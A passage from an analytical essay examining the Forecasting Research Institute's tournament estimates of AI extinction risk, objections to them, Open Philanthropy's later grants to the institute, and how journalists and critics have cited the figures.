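These are medians of separate answers, so the rows do not have to add up. Over a thousand years the two groups nearly agree, and the skeptics mainly expect the trouble to come later. 80,000 Hours' newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presented this as its main idea. The result is interesting, but I would not put much weight on anyone's forecast for the year 3023, and several participants also doubted their own long-run numbers.

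The remaining explanation was a difference in worldview. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted untested theories. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps. One concerned participant said that skeptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, which gives a small chance of extinction, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive, which gives a small chance of survival.

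This description seems accurate, but FRI did not test it. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that we don't know whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, it could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical evidence favors the opposing view. FRI listed the question for future research.

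### Objections to the 0.12%

The study chose people from opposite ends of the debate, which guaranteed a gap between them. Their medians of 0.12% and 20% therefore don't show what a typical superforecaster or AI expert believes, and quoting the 0.12% as "the superforecasters' view" is a mistake. In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, one participant argued that failing to persuade randomly chosen superforecasters would be very different evidence from failing to persuade ones selected for confidently disagreeing.

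A superforecaster who had taken part only in the original tournament replied that the superforecasters there were close to a random selection, and that debate had not raised their estimates either. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics added that the skeptics could still have raised their estimates by a few points if closer study had revealed flaws in their reasoning.

These replies are fairly convincing about persuasion. The 1% cut-off was also less extreme than it sounds, because the median among the tournament's superforecasters was 0.38%, so more than half of them would have met it. But FRI picked eleven people from that large pool partly for the quality of their reasoning, and people who have defended a position well may be harder to persuade than the rest. FRI was open about this selection, and it needed people who strongly disagreed because it wanted to understand their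 disagreement.

Another participant has complained that readers routinely misinterpret the study. This person wrote that many of the skeptics thought AI could be enormously important and only doubted that it would kill literally everyone. The participant also guessed that the skeptics would give higher numbers if asked again, since the project took place just after the release of GPT-4. The participant slightly misstated the question, which covered unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, but is right about the larger point, because the question left out futures in which people survive without any control over what happens to them.

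The skeptics' other answers support the complaint. They gave a 7.6% chance to the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100, more than 60 times the 0.12% they gave to existential catastrophe. Several objected to being called unconcerned, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

FRI answered a similar objection about the definition by citing the question about 60% of humanity dying, where the gap was smaller but still very large. It had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find a satisfactory way to specify a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Its concerned advisers also thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. FRI accepted that its question about AI displacing humans measured takeover poorly, since it would also count a future in which people happily left decisions to AI advisers.

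The narrow definition probably lowered both groups' estimates, and some of the most worried people agreed to it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the project was designed to produce the most alarming number available.

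## Publication, a prize and later grants

In the first half of 2023, Open Philanthropy was already paying the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) about $2.1 million a year while FRI finished the tournament report. Nobody could change the forecasts by then, but FRI could have delayed their release, put the superforecasters' estimates where few people would see them, or explained them away. Open Philanthropy could also have shown displeasure afterwards by giving FRI less money.

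### Eight months from forecasts to report

The participants made their last updates on 31 October 2022, and FRI released the report on 10 July 2023, a little over eight months later. That is an ordinary delay for a project this large. The report is 754 pages long, and the team had to work through more than five million words of participants' explanations. In the same months, the team launched a new institute and ran the follow-up study of people who disagreed about AI. That study had only 22 participants, and FRI took even longer to publish it, nine or ten months.

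OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during the delay, and nobody could cite the 0.38% in the public argument about AI in spring 2023. This would have suited a funder who wanted people to worry. But the delay also kept the experts' 3% out of the argument, and there is no sign that anyone planned it.

### Which figures FRI put first

The Forecasting Research Institute listed five main findings in its release announcement, none of which included the AI extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%. The first finding covered all causes combined. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The second finding was that the two groups disagreed most about AI, but it included no figures.

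Someone who read only the announcement might therefore have remembered 1% for the superforecasters, more than twice their estimate for AI, and 6% for the experts, twice theirs. Leading with the combined figures made both groups sound more worried, so it is hard to see that choice as a way of hiding one group's view.

The abstract of the full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), similarly emphasizes "large-scale disagreement and minimal convergence of beliefs". This describes the tournament fairly, but a less cautious team could have led with the finding that proven forecasters thought AI extinction very unlikely. A funder worried about AI could accept FRI's emphasis on disagreement more easily than a conclusion in favor of the superforecasters. The researchers also had a good scientific reason for this emphasis, since they could not know which group was right.

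Other choices in the announcement are harder to explain as attempts to please Open Philanthropy. FRI's fourth finding was that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates. FRI could easily have left this in the body of a very long report.

FRI also passed up an accurate headline that would have made the low number sound alarming: "Superforecasters say AI is five times as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity." One reader copied the report's extinction estimates into the comments and calculated that the superforecasters' figure for nuclear war, 0.074%, was about a fifth of their figure for AI.

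A number can be hard to find in a 754-page document even if nobody meant to hide it, and another reader asked for a more convenient version. FRI had planned ten shorter posts on the results, six of them about AI, although it later cut one of the six. The AI medians appeared in this series. Two of the planned posts compared the tournament's forecasts with inputs to other people's models of AI progress, including one by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. FRI was thus prepared to publicly check the work of a staff member at its main funder. Choosing her model for comparison may also show how much attention FRI paid to Open Philanthropy's views.

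FRI announced in the introduction to the series, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, that it planned to run the tournament again and open the questions to more forecasters.

### Outside evaluators and the journal version

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the report. *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) appeared on 29 July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on 1 August.

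The Unjournal later asked Claude, a language model, to compare the evaluators' suggestions with the changes in the journal version. According to the result, *Deep Analysis*, the main criticisms were statistical. The evaluators thought the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, the researchers had not measured how far participants' answers depended on one another, and the method of combining forecasts was inappropriate. They also questioned the choice of experts, the lack of training, the handling of dropouts and the method for getting estimates of rare events, and worried that showing participants earlier forecasts had anchored their answers.

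None of these criticisms concerns the funders, and most apply to the high estimates as much as the low ones. If the intervals were too narrow, for instance, both the 3% and the 0.38% estimates were less certain than they looked.

The journal version was 18 pages instead of 754, so the researchers had to leave out nearly everything. They added data and code so that others could repeat the analysis. They also conceded that not requiring anonymity at every stage may have been a mistake, since more of it might have made it easier for people to change their minds without looking weak. By Claude's account, the researchers did not add the statistical work the evaluators had asked for, and they cut their discussion of dropouts to a footnote.

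One of the reported cuts could matter for funder bias. The working paper included the survey in which the public's estimates fell sharply after the organisers switched to odds and added examples. This is probably the most awkward finding for anyone who relies on the high estimates. Apart from a general remark in the abstract, the journal version apparently doesn't discuss how best to ask about rare events. The need to cut 97% of the pages is a better explanation for this than a wish to soften the finding, especially as the survey was of the public and not the tournament's participants.

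*Deep Analysis* also puts the chance that the evaluations materially influenced any of the revisions at 20% to 35%. I would ignore that figure, since nobody can derive it from comparing two texts. The timing suggests that the journal's own reviewers had more influence, because the evaluations appeared in late summer 2024 and the journal seems to have accepted the paper around November.

Three months after that date, Open Philanthropy made its largest grants to FRI, and the two organisations were probably discussing them by November. Josh Rosenberg, one of the paper's five authors, was FRI's chief executive and had more reason than most to care about the next grant. Yet Karger and colleagues reported in the abstract that strong proponents of AI risk had overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

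The abstract includes no equally pointed remark about the skeptics, though the researchers did acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict unprecedented events. If FRI had been softening its results for a worried funder, we would expect it to explain why the superforecasters might be wrong and avoid criticizing the worried participants, but it did nearly the opposite in the abstract, which is the part of the paper that most people read.

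### The prize and the grants that followed

In September 2023, two months after the release, Open Philanthropy gave FRI a $75,000 prize "in recognition of their recently published writeup" of the tournament. It gave no further reason on its grant page, but Schukraft praised the results that month as a challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI, and that probably explains the prize.

The prize was twice the average award in Schukraft's essay contest, but equal to only about two weeks of FRI's existing funding from Open Philanthropy. It could not have influenced the report unless FRI expected it. Its significance is mainly symbolic. In its own published record of the prize, Good Ventures names the tournament writeup as the work it rewarded, so the prize was not general support that happened to follow an awkward result.

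Much larger sums followed.

| Award date | Amount | Purpose | Open Philanthropy's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $75,000 | Prize for the tournament report | Global catastrophic risks |
| Probably after September 2023 | $60,000 | Analysis of accuracy in past forecasting competitions | Forecasting |
| April 2024 | $125,000 | Defining and forecasting "red-line" evaluations of AI | Risks from advanced AI |
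| April 2024 | $100,000 | A test of how well language models forecast | Risks from advanced AI |
| October 2024 | $358,850 | Defining and forecasting "tripwire" evaluations of AI | Risks from advanced AI |
| October 2024 | $1,071,000 over two years | A panel of AI experts | Risks from advanced AI |
| February 2025 | $10,080,000 over three years | General support | Forecasting |

These awards total about $11.9 million. They, the December 2022 grants and the $150,000 for the follow-up study brought Open Philanthropy's commitments to FRI to at least $18.3 million by early 2025.

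The date of the $60,000 grant is uncertain, though the sum is too small for the date to matter much. Good Ventures classes the grant under forecasting, which Open Philanthropy made a separate cause area in 2023, so the grant was probably made in 2023 or later. Open Philanthropy also lists it above the September 2023 prize in a list that otherwise runs from newest to oldest, which suggests it came after the prize.

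Four of the grants, totaling about $1.65 million, came under Open Philanthropy's work on risks from advanced AI, the area whose assumptions the tournament had challenged. These grants are somewhat better evidence of tolerance than funding for forecasting in general, because grantmakers who care about forecasting methods might be happy with any well-run tournament, while people working on AI risk had more reason to be annoyed by the superforecasters' low estimates.

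But these grants fit the weak form of the "doom funding" charge quite well, since most of them paid the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to study danger. A red line is a level of capability that an AI system should not cross, and a tripwire is a result that should prompt stronger safeguards. One grant in 2024 gave FRI three months to turn possible red lines into precise tests and forecast the results. In October, FRI received another grant, nearly three times as large, for similar work on tripwires. Neither grant required a frightening answer, but the questions were based on the assumption that dangerous abilities are worth watching for.

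Open Philanthropy described the purpose of the expert panel in two ways. In *Forecasting Research Initiative AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, which gets the institute's name slightly wrong, the experts were to forecast "the likelihood of potentially harmful AI capabilities" and developmental benchmarks. What appears to be a later version gives the same grant amount but lists the topics as AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts and others. Critics of "doom funding" would be less likely to predict the second description, because a panel on adoption and economic effects can report that AI is useful, disappointing or slow to spread.

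The $100,000 grant for testing language models supported a collaboration with the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy awarded it through an open call for ways to measure how well AI agents do consequential real-world tasks, so FRI had to apply for it.

### A higher yearly rate, and more dependence

The February 2025 grants come to $3.36 million a year, 60% more than the $2.10 million a year that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) was due under the December 2022 grants. If both sets ran from their award dates, they overlapped for about ten months, when FRI was receiving roughly $5.5 million a year. The second set may instead have been meant to start when the first ran out.

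A 60% rise over two years certainly doesn't look like a punishment for FRI. But Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety was growing even faster, so the rise looks more like what a grantee in good standing could expect than a special reward.

The purposes of the funding also changed. The earlier money was for a forecasting platform and experiments on forecasting techniques. The later grants to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) cover "foundational research into the methodological challenges of existential risk forecasts", estimates of those risks, and early warning signals. The methodological research could easily produce results unwelcome to Open Philanthropy, which funds it. For example, if FRI finds that people exaggerate small probabilities when they answer in percentages, the high estimates of AI risk will be less convincing.

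Good Ventures lists the 2025 award to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) as "General Support". General support usually gives a grantee more freedom to choose its projects than a series of small grants does. FRI may therefore have become more independent in its daily decisions, even as more of its budget came to depend on the renewal of a single grant.

A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's tax filings lists revenue of $235,000 in 2023 and $3.1 million in 2024. It also lists zero expenses in both years, which cannot be right for an institute with paid staff, so the revenue figures deserve some caution.

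FRI's revenue for 2023 was probably tiny because of accounting rules. American charities usually record an unconditional grant in the year the donor promises it, even if the money arrives over several years. Most of the $6.3 million awarded in December 2022 would then count as 2022 revenue. The prize and the grant for the follow-up study total $225,000, which would be nearly all of FRI's 2023 revenue if both fell in that year.

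In 2024 the four grants from Open Philanthropy's AI programme made up 53% of FRI's revenue, assuming FRI recorded them in full. The other $1.45 million or so may have come from other donors or from other Open Philanthropy funding. So Open Philanthropy probably supplied at least half of FRI's new money that year, and FRI was still spending what it had received earlier. The 2025 grants were more than three times FRI's entire 2024 revenue, so a donor of that size would be hard to replace.

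### The Forecasting Fund closes

After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, its forecasting programme was called the Forecasting Fund. In early 2026 the fund was inviting proposals for AI systems that could forecast or help people reason well, and planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on them. It stopped taking applications in early February. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced in an update to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding the fund down. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to support fewer than planned.

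The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving wrote that it would "continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds", and gave Navigating Transformative AI as an example. It did not say why it had closed the fund.

A critic who suspects funder bias could guess that the closure came because the funder had tired of forecasters who did not share its fears, while a defender could guess that the fund had done its job. There is no evidence for either guess, though the timing counts a little against the critic's, since the closure came almost three years after the tournament report and only a year after the largest grants to FRI.

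It did matter to FRI. The fund gave about $15.9 million in 2025, by one outside estimate. If that includes the whole February award, FRI received almost two thirds of the total. No new grant to FRI in 2026 is known, but that means little while FRI still has money from an award meant to last three years.

Coefficient Giving has kept funding quantitative research on AI elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data and projections on AI trends, reports on its page *Our Funding* that it received about $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, including $22.7 million in general support in October. This funding makes a general loss of interest in measuring AI's progress unlikely, though it doesn't show what Coefficient Giving thinks of FRI.

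The Long-Term Future Fund, which helped pay for the tournament, is closing too. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that will concentrate on AI safety and governance but also support forecasting. Both funders have therefore moved forecasting into programmes that are mainly about AI. A grantmaking team devoted to forecasting might fund a study of elections because it improves the methods, but grantmakers who work on AI will more often want forecasts that are useful to their own field. That could narrow the questions FRI gets money to ask, even if nobody tells it what to answer.

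### A dispute over whether forecasting deserves the money

Some people who know forecasting well welcomed the fund's closure. In 2026 a former number-one forecaster on Manifold, an online prediction market, argued that effective altruists should stop funding the field. The critic estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on FRI, and said the spending had achieved little.

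The critic compared forecasting with blockchain, a tool whose enthusiasts look for problems it might solve. Supporters of other causes could point to results, such as hens out of cages or lives saved by malaria nets, but the critic said nobody could name a forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision about something important. The critic argued that a funder that makes risky bets in the hope of a few great successes also has to drop the ones that fail. The critic suspected that forecasting had survived because the sort of people who become effective altruists enjoy it as a game and feel productive doing it.

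This complaint differs from the "doom funding" charge. The critic claimed that FRI's numbers had made no difference, not that they were too high or too low. If that is right, it also suggests an innocent but unflattering reason for the renewals. Open Philanthropy may have kept paying for forecasts because its staff liked forecasting, regardless of the low estimates.

Rosenberg disclosed the conflict of interest and replied that much of FRI's influence was confidential. FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable systems need stronger safeguards, and had advised senior American national security officials. It had also done commissioned research to guide Coefficient Giving's grants. Rosenberg thought the fairest comparison was with organisations that publish data or policy research for anyone to use, whose effects are always hard to trace.

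One of Rosenberg's examples was the tournament, which he said had partly inspired Open Philanthropy to launch a call for better AI benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. Participants had predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. Worried and unworried participants also expected much the same scores, so progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle their disagreement about AI's impact. Open Philanthropy's staff told FRI that these forecasts had played a part in the decision, and they cited the tournament in the published call.

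This is the best evidence that the funder used the results instead of just praising them. But the result it used, the participants' expectation of rapid progress, challenged nobody at Open Philanthropy. FRI probably received its $100,000 in April 2024 through the same call. If so, FRI's report helped to create a source of money for FRI. That is not improper, but it shows how closely the two organisations' work had become connected.

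Rosenberg conceded that he had been underwhelmed by the accuracy of both experts and superforecasters on AI progress, and that he was unsure whether forecasting research would prove useful enough. He also defended FRI's work with an argument that a funder who wanted to spread alarm should dislike. He said people need to compare the AI safety community's forecasts with those of more typical experts to know how far to trust each group. He had been surprised by how few experts expected AI to transform the world in the way many safety researchers and company leaders expect.

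The critic answered that it is hard to persuade people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it, and offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private evidence. Another commenter said the reply contained little apart from AI. Rosenberg accepted that most of FRI's money had gone to AI projects or to automating forecasting, and said people should judge FRI mainly on that work.

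He also said that FRI describes the confidential cases to its funders, who assess how valuable they were. This is sensible for a funder deciding whether to renew a grant, but outsiders can't check the assessment, and a funder may be assessing cases in which it was the organisation FRI helped.

### What the renewals are evidence of

Open Philanthropy renewed FRI's funding after the tournament. Critics would have treated a cut as strong evidence of bias, with some justification, so the renewals must count somewhat against the claim that Open Philanthropy punishes unwelcome results. They would be stronger evidence if we knew how often it renews grants in general. If it renews nearly all of them, FRI's case shows that a low estimate did not end FRI's funding, but not whether a high one would have brought it more money.

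The renewals are weaker evidence against funder bias than they seem, because some of the tournament's results supported Open Philanthropy's concerns about AI. The experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 3%, and even the superforecasters wanted more money and researchers to go to AI than to any other risk.

I think Open Philanthropy most likely paid for a method it valued and a team it trusted, and would have done so even if the superforecasters had put the risk of AI extinction at 5%. Its staff had used forecasts in their own work for years, and the grants' stated purposes were to improve methods and produce useful estimates, whether high or low. This counts against the strong form of the charge but has no bearing on the weak form, which predicts renewals whatever the results.

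The same payments also make the tournament a poor guide to FRI's later research. When the superforecasters gave their estimates, Open Philanthropy was paying none of the tournament's costs. By 2025 FRI's researchers were choosing questions, recruiting experts and writing up results while one donor supplied much of their income. The journal abstract and Rosenberg's remarks suggest the researchers still say things this donor may not like, but their independence in 2022 doesn't show that a study they design in 2026 will be free of the donor's influence.

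The 2025 grants should run out around February 2028. The Forecasting Fund no longer exists, so any renewal from Coefficient Giving will have to come from another of its funds, quite possibly the one for AI.

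## How skeptics, critics and the press used the numbers

Journalists began citing the tournament in July 2023, as soon as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) released its report. Since then, skeptics about AI risk have quoted the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, and people worried about it have quoted the experts' 3%. Some critics quote both to argue that nobody knows how large the risk is. People who cite the numbers rarely mention who paid for the study.

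### The first press reports

The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* stated under its headline that superforecasters "are more optimistic about the future than AI experts". It opened with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1945 offered his colleagues a bet on whether the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, had already calculated that it almost certainly would not. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for AI, a point that critics of the tournament later emphasized.

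Digital Watch's short summary, *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, repeated the magazine's figures. It listed the superforecasters' and experts' estimates separately for catastrophe (2.1% and 12%) and extinction (0.38% and 3%), which many later writers did not do.

Vox presented the same results as bad news. Matthews (2023), in *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*, led with the estimates of extinction risk from all causes combined, 1% from superforecasters and 6% from experts, and called them "astonishingly large". He wrote that, by the experts' estimate, humanity is less likely to reach 2100 than a man with prostate cancer is to live five more years, and that even the superforecasters' estimate is higher than an average person's chance of a tax audit.

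Matthews, who identifies as an effective altruist, also had doubts about the experts. He worried about groupthink, saying that 42% of respondents had attended an effective altruism meetup. That figure applies only to the experts. The share among all participants was about a quarter, and only 9% of the superforecasters had attended one, so his mistake makes the superforecasters look much closer to the movement than they were.

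His article compares specialists' extinction estimates with those of other experts. The AI experts put AI extinction at 3%, and experts on other risks put it at 2%. For nuclear extinction, the nuclear experts gave 0.55% and the other experts 0.19%. Both groups of specialists therefore thought their own subject more dangerous than other experts did, but the ratio was about 1.5 for AI and almost 3 for nuclear weapons. If money for AI safety had greatly inflated the AI experts' estimates, we would expect their ratio to be the larger one. This is only modest evidence against funder bias, because there were just 12 nuclear experts, and experts on other risks may have picked up worry about AI from the same circles as the AI experts.

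Another detail, however, fits the weak form of the "doom funding" charge, that money selects people and questions. Karger told Matthews that participants who were concerned about AI specifically mentioned deferring to the work of Toby Ord and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy. The organisation did not pay those participants, but some of them relied on its research. A funder could raise a study's median estimate in this way without interfering in the study itself.

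Besides the tournament, Matthews cited an argument by three economics writers that interest rates should be very high if investors expected human-level AI soon, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. Rates were not unusually high. Two months after Matthews wrote, Open Philanthropy gave that argument a $50,000 first prize in its essay contest.

### Quoting the low figure against alarm

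Readers were blunter in online discussions that summer. One reasoned that Tetlock's earlier research had shown superforecasters predict much better than domain experts, so everyone should revise their views on AI risk.

Others replied that the best-known comparison between the two groups was unfair. It combined the superforecasters' forecasts using the Good Judgment Project's own method, but took the experts' forecasts from a prediction market with few trades. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well. If that is right, the superforecasters' record is a reason to take their 0.38% estimate seriously, but it doesn't justify ignoring the 3% estimate.

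Skeptics who say that "the forecasters" think AI risk is low are also relying on only one group of good forecasters. Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record, published much higher estimates in September 2022, while the tournament was running.

Some skeptics prefer the 0.12% estimate from FRI's follow-up study to the tournament's 0.38%. FRI picked the follow-up's participants for their skepticism, so the tournament's figure, which is still very low, is the better one for this argument. One writer called 0.12% the average for superforecasters, claimed that nearly all of them were skeptics, and said that months of discussion with AI safety advocates had ruled out ignorance as an explanation.

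One full-time forecaster told a writer who had cited the tournament that most professional forecasters have far less faith in superforecasters' long-range predictions than the writer did, given the lack of feedback on such questions.

### Quoting the same study in support of worry

*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, a page of answers for newcomers to AI safety, cites the tournament's figures without disputing them and treats even the low ones as worryingly high. It gives the probability of extinction as 3% for the experts and 0.4%, after rounding, for the superforecasters, and the probability of catastrophe as 12% and 2%. The page also quotes estimates of about 20% from two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, which make the tournament's experts look moderate.

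This use is fair, since few people would board an aeroplane with a 1 in 260 chance of crashing. Karger invited a similar use in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris when he said the estimates for all causes "seem very big". But he added that nobody knows how to forecast very unlikely events well, and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

Many of the people most worried about AI think the 3% estimate is too low, so they don't rely on it. One effective altruist, who normally defers to the average forecast, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50% and noticed that the tournament had not changed his estimate. He suspected that people who gave very low numbers did not understand how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, though he admitted that this assumption might be biased. He also found inconsistent forecasts on the public forecasting site Metaculus.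 Forecasters on one question gave extinction from any cause by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while forecasts on a related series of questions implied about a 12% chance that more than 95% of people would die.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave a half-joking reason for not changing his own estimate much. The superforecasters and experts had both refused to change their minds after learning that the other group disagreed with them. Alexander called this "an endorsement of non-updating" from both groups and asked who he was to disagree with such luminaries.

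The joke has a serious point, because people who had read the opposing arguments for months did not find them convincing. But the two groups' final estimates, 3% and 0.38%, were about eight times apart and can't both be right, so at least one group was wrong not to move. An outsider can also give some weight to each estimate, which neither group did. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, cites statements by Alexander that put the chance of extinction from AI at one in three and one in five. Someone who started at one in three and gave the tournament a quarter of the weight, split evenly between the two estimates, would move to about 25%, a noticeable change from evidence they mostly distrust.

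### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using either number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use such estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they chose the tournament as their main example because they considered it the best-run exercise of its kind. They praised its transparency and thanked Karger for comments on a draft.

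They use the tournament to show how widely the estimates vary. The middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. At least a quarter of the AI experts therefore gave a lower number than the median superforecaster, which the usual comparison of medians (3% and 0.38%) doesn't show.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither past cases nor a reliable theory to justify a probability of AI extinction. Insurers, by contrast, can use records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons, they found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI accidentally killing people by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

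That leaves the forecaster's track record, where their argument is more original. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. The second badly exaggerates every tiny risk. Yet if the two forecast different sets of events, showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring and about a trillion under the Brier score. The floor affects only about one event in a hundred, and even then it barely worsens the score.

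Those totals would be smaller if both forecasters answered the same questions, because most of the luck would cancel out. A rough calculation then gives about 100,000 questions under either rule, which is still impractical, since the whole tournament had 172. A superforecaster with an excellent record could therefore give 0.38% to an event with a true probability of one in a million, and nobody could detect the error from the record.

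Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most errors are overestimates. Under logarithmic scoring, someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so it is safer to guess high. They also think concern about AI draws people into forecasting, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. This second point fits the tournament's superforecasters poorly. Few of them had attended effective altruism meetups, and they had earned their status in contests held between 2011 and 2015, mostly by forecasting politics and world events.

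The essay is less neutral between high and low estimates than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who must use one of the two figures should use the superforecasters'. They leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because they think people who want to restrict AI development have to justify their numbers first. That is a defensible political principle about who bears the burden of proof in a democracy, but it has no bearing on whether 0.38% is too low. One reader objected that the uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would probably increase it.

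Commentators worried about AI were harsher. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accused Kapoor and Narayanan of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argued that probabilities for unique and distant events can be useful, including for policy. Hickman worked for Metaculus and had co-written the tournament report, so she had a professional stake in that conclusion.

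Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence about policy is how officials interpret these numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. That is five times the AI experts' figure for extinction, although she may have had a broader outcome in mind. If people can consider 15% optimistic and 1% astonishingly large, a policymaker can learn little from the number alone about how worried to be.

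The choice of estimate matters more if an official multiplies it by the number of lives at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor point out with alarm that even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives would seem to justify enormous spending or a halt to AI development. A skeptic who cites 0.38% to argue for doing nothing also has to reject this calculation, because the low estimate alone doesn't support that conclusion.

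### P(doom) in the news in 2026

Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (September 2025) focused more on the participants' short-run accuracy than on their extinction estimates. The extinction numbers returned to the news a year later, when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he thought AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Journalists started explaining "P(doom)", the industry's shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster.

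In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) used the tournament to argue that all extinction estimates are hunches. Shendruk pointed out that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%. The highest group median, 4.75%, came from the general experts on existential risk. Shendruk argued that combining the estimates only turns many baseless numbers into one.

The spread is a good reason to distrust any individual's P(doom), but it shows only that most of the estimates must be wrong. Some may still be better informed than others. The article also misstated Hubinger's timeframe, changing "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which would make his claim far more extreme.

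Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, asked what the numbers are for in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their total might have been exactly right, but they had not considered whether people would use mainframes or laptops, and the company sold mainframes. Similarly, a government could not tell from even a perfectly accurate P(doom) which systems to regulate, or how.

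Harford used newer figures from FRI's Automated AI Risk Outlook, in which AI models do the forecasting, instead of the tournament's. The models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and Harford drily noted that they did not foresee our imminent demise. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts had given 0.35% and 5% for a similar catastrophe, and the superforecasters 0.01% and 0.73%. The models' figures are only upper limits, so their actual estimates could be closer to either group's, but a 5% risk that looked alarming beside the superforecasters' estimate looked mild beside Hubinger's.

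The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) made a similar contrast when it launched the project. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compared the 25% chance of extinction given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with expert estimates of a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Extinction is the narrower outcome, so the real disagreement would be even larger than these figures suggest. The comparison is an odd choice for a worried funder's grantee, because it makes a famous warning look extreme.

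### Who mentioned the money

| Source | Date | Figures from the tournament | Extinction and catastrophe | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | 2023 | Both groups, AI only | Kept apart | Not mentioned |
| Matthews | July 2023 | Both groups, mainly all causes | Kept apart | Not mentioned |
| Schukraft | September 2023 | None; praises the results as a whole | Not discussed | Says Open Philanthropy gave nothing specifically for it |
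| Narayanan and Kapoor | July 2024 | Both groups, with the spread | Kept apart | Not mentioned |
| Shendruk | September 2026 | Medians and spread of several groups | Extinction only | Not mentioned |

These writers mostly did not discuss the study's funding, and none of them got it wrong. Shendruk's omission is the most surprising, because Shendruk writes in the same article that when AI insiders warn of extinction, someone is probably benefiting from the hype. It would have been natural to ask whether that applied to the study the article relied on.

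Some readers raised the question of motive when the results came out. One wrote that AI safety workers have a giant financial and status incentive to inflate the danger, because their jobs depend on it. Another replied that this argument is too easy to reverse, since AI developers make more money if people think the risk is small. A third doubted that anyone looking for wealth or fame would go into AI safety.

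One reply was that selection could affect both groups' medians. People who think AI is unlikely to kill everyone probably don't become AI safety researchers, which raises the experts' median. A talented forecaster who became very worried might also leave forecasting to work on the problem, which would lower the superforecasters' median. Nobody has measured how often either happens.

A search found no published defence of Open Philanthropy that cites the tournament as a counterexample to claims of funder bias. People may make this argument mainly in conversation. Open Philanthropy had an obvious opportunity to make it when announcing FRI's prize, but did not. In a footnote to the announcement, Schukraft stated that Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament, and disclosed its later grants to FRI. If Open Philanthropy had wanted to use the low estimates to prove its independence,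 it could have left out the footnote and let readers assume it had paid for the tournament.

### Findings against interest

If some skeptics distrust research on AI risk because philanthropists fund it, it is not obvious why they should trust the 0.38% estimate they quote. The Musk Foundation and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for the tournament that produced it.

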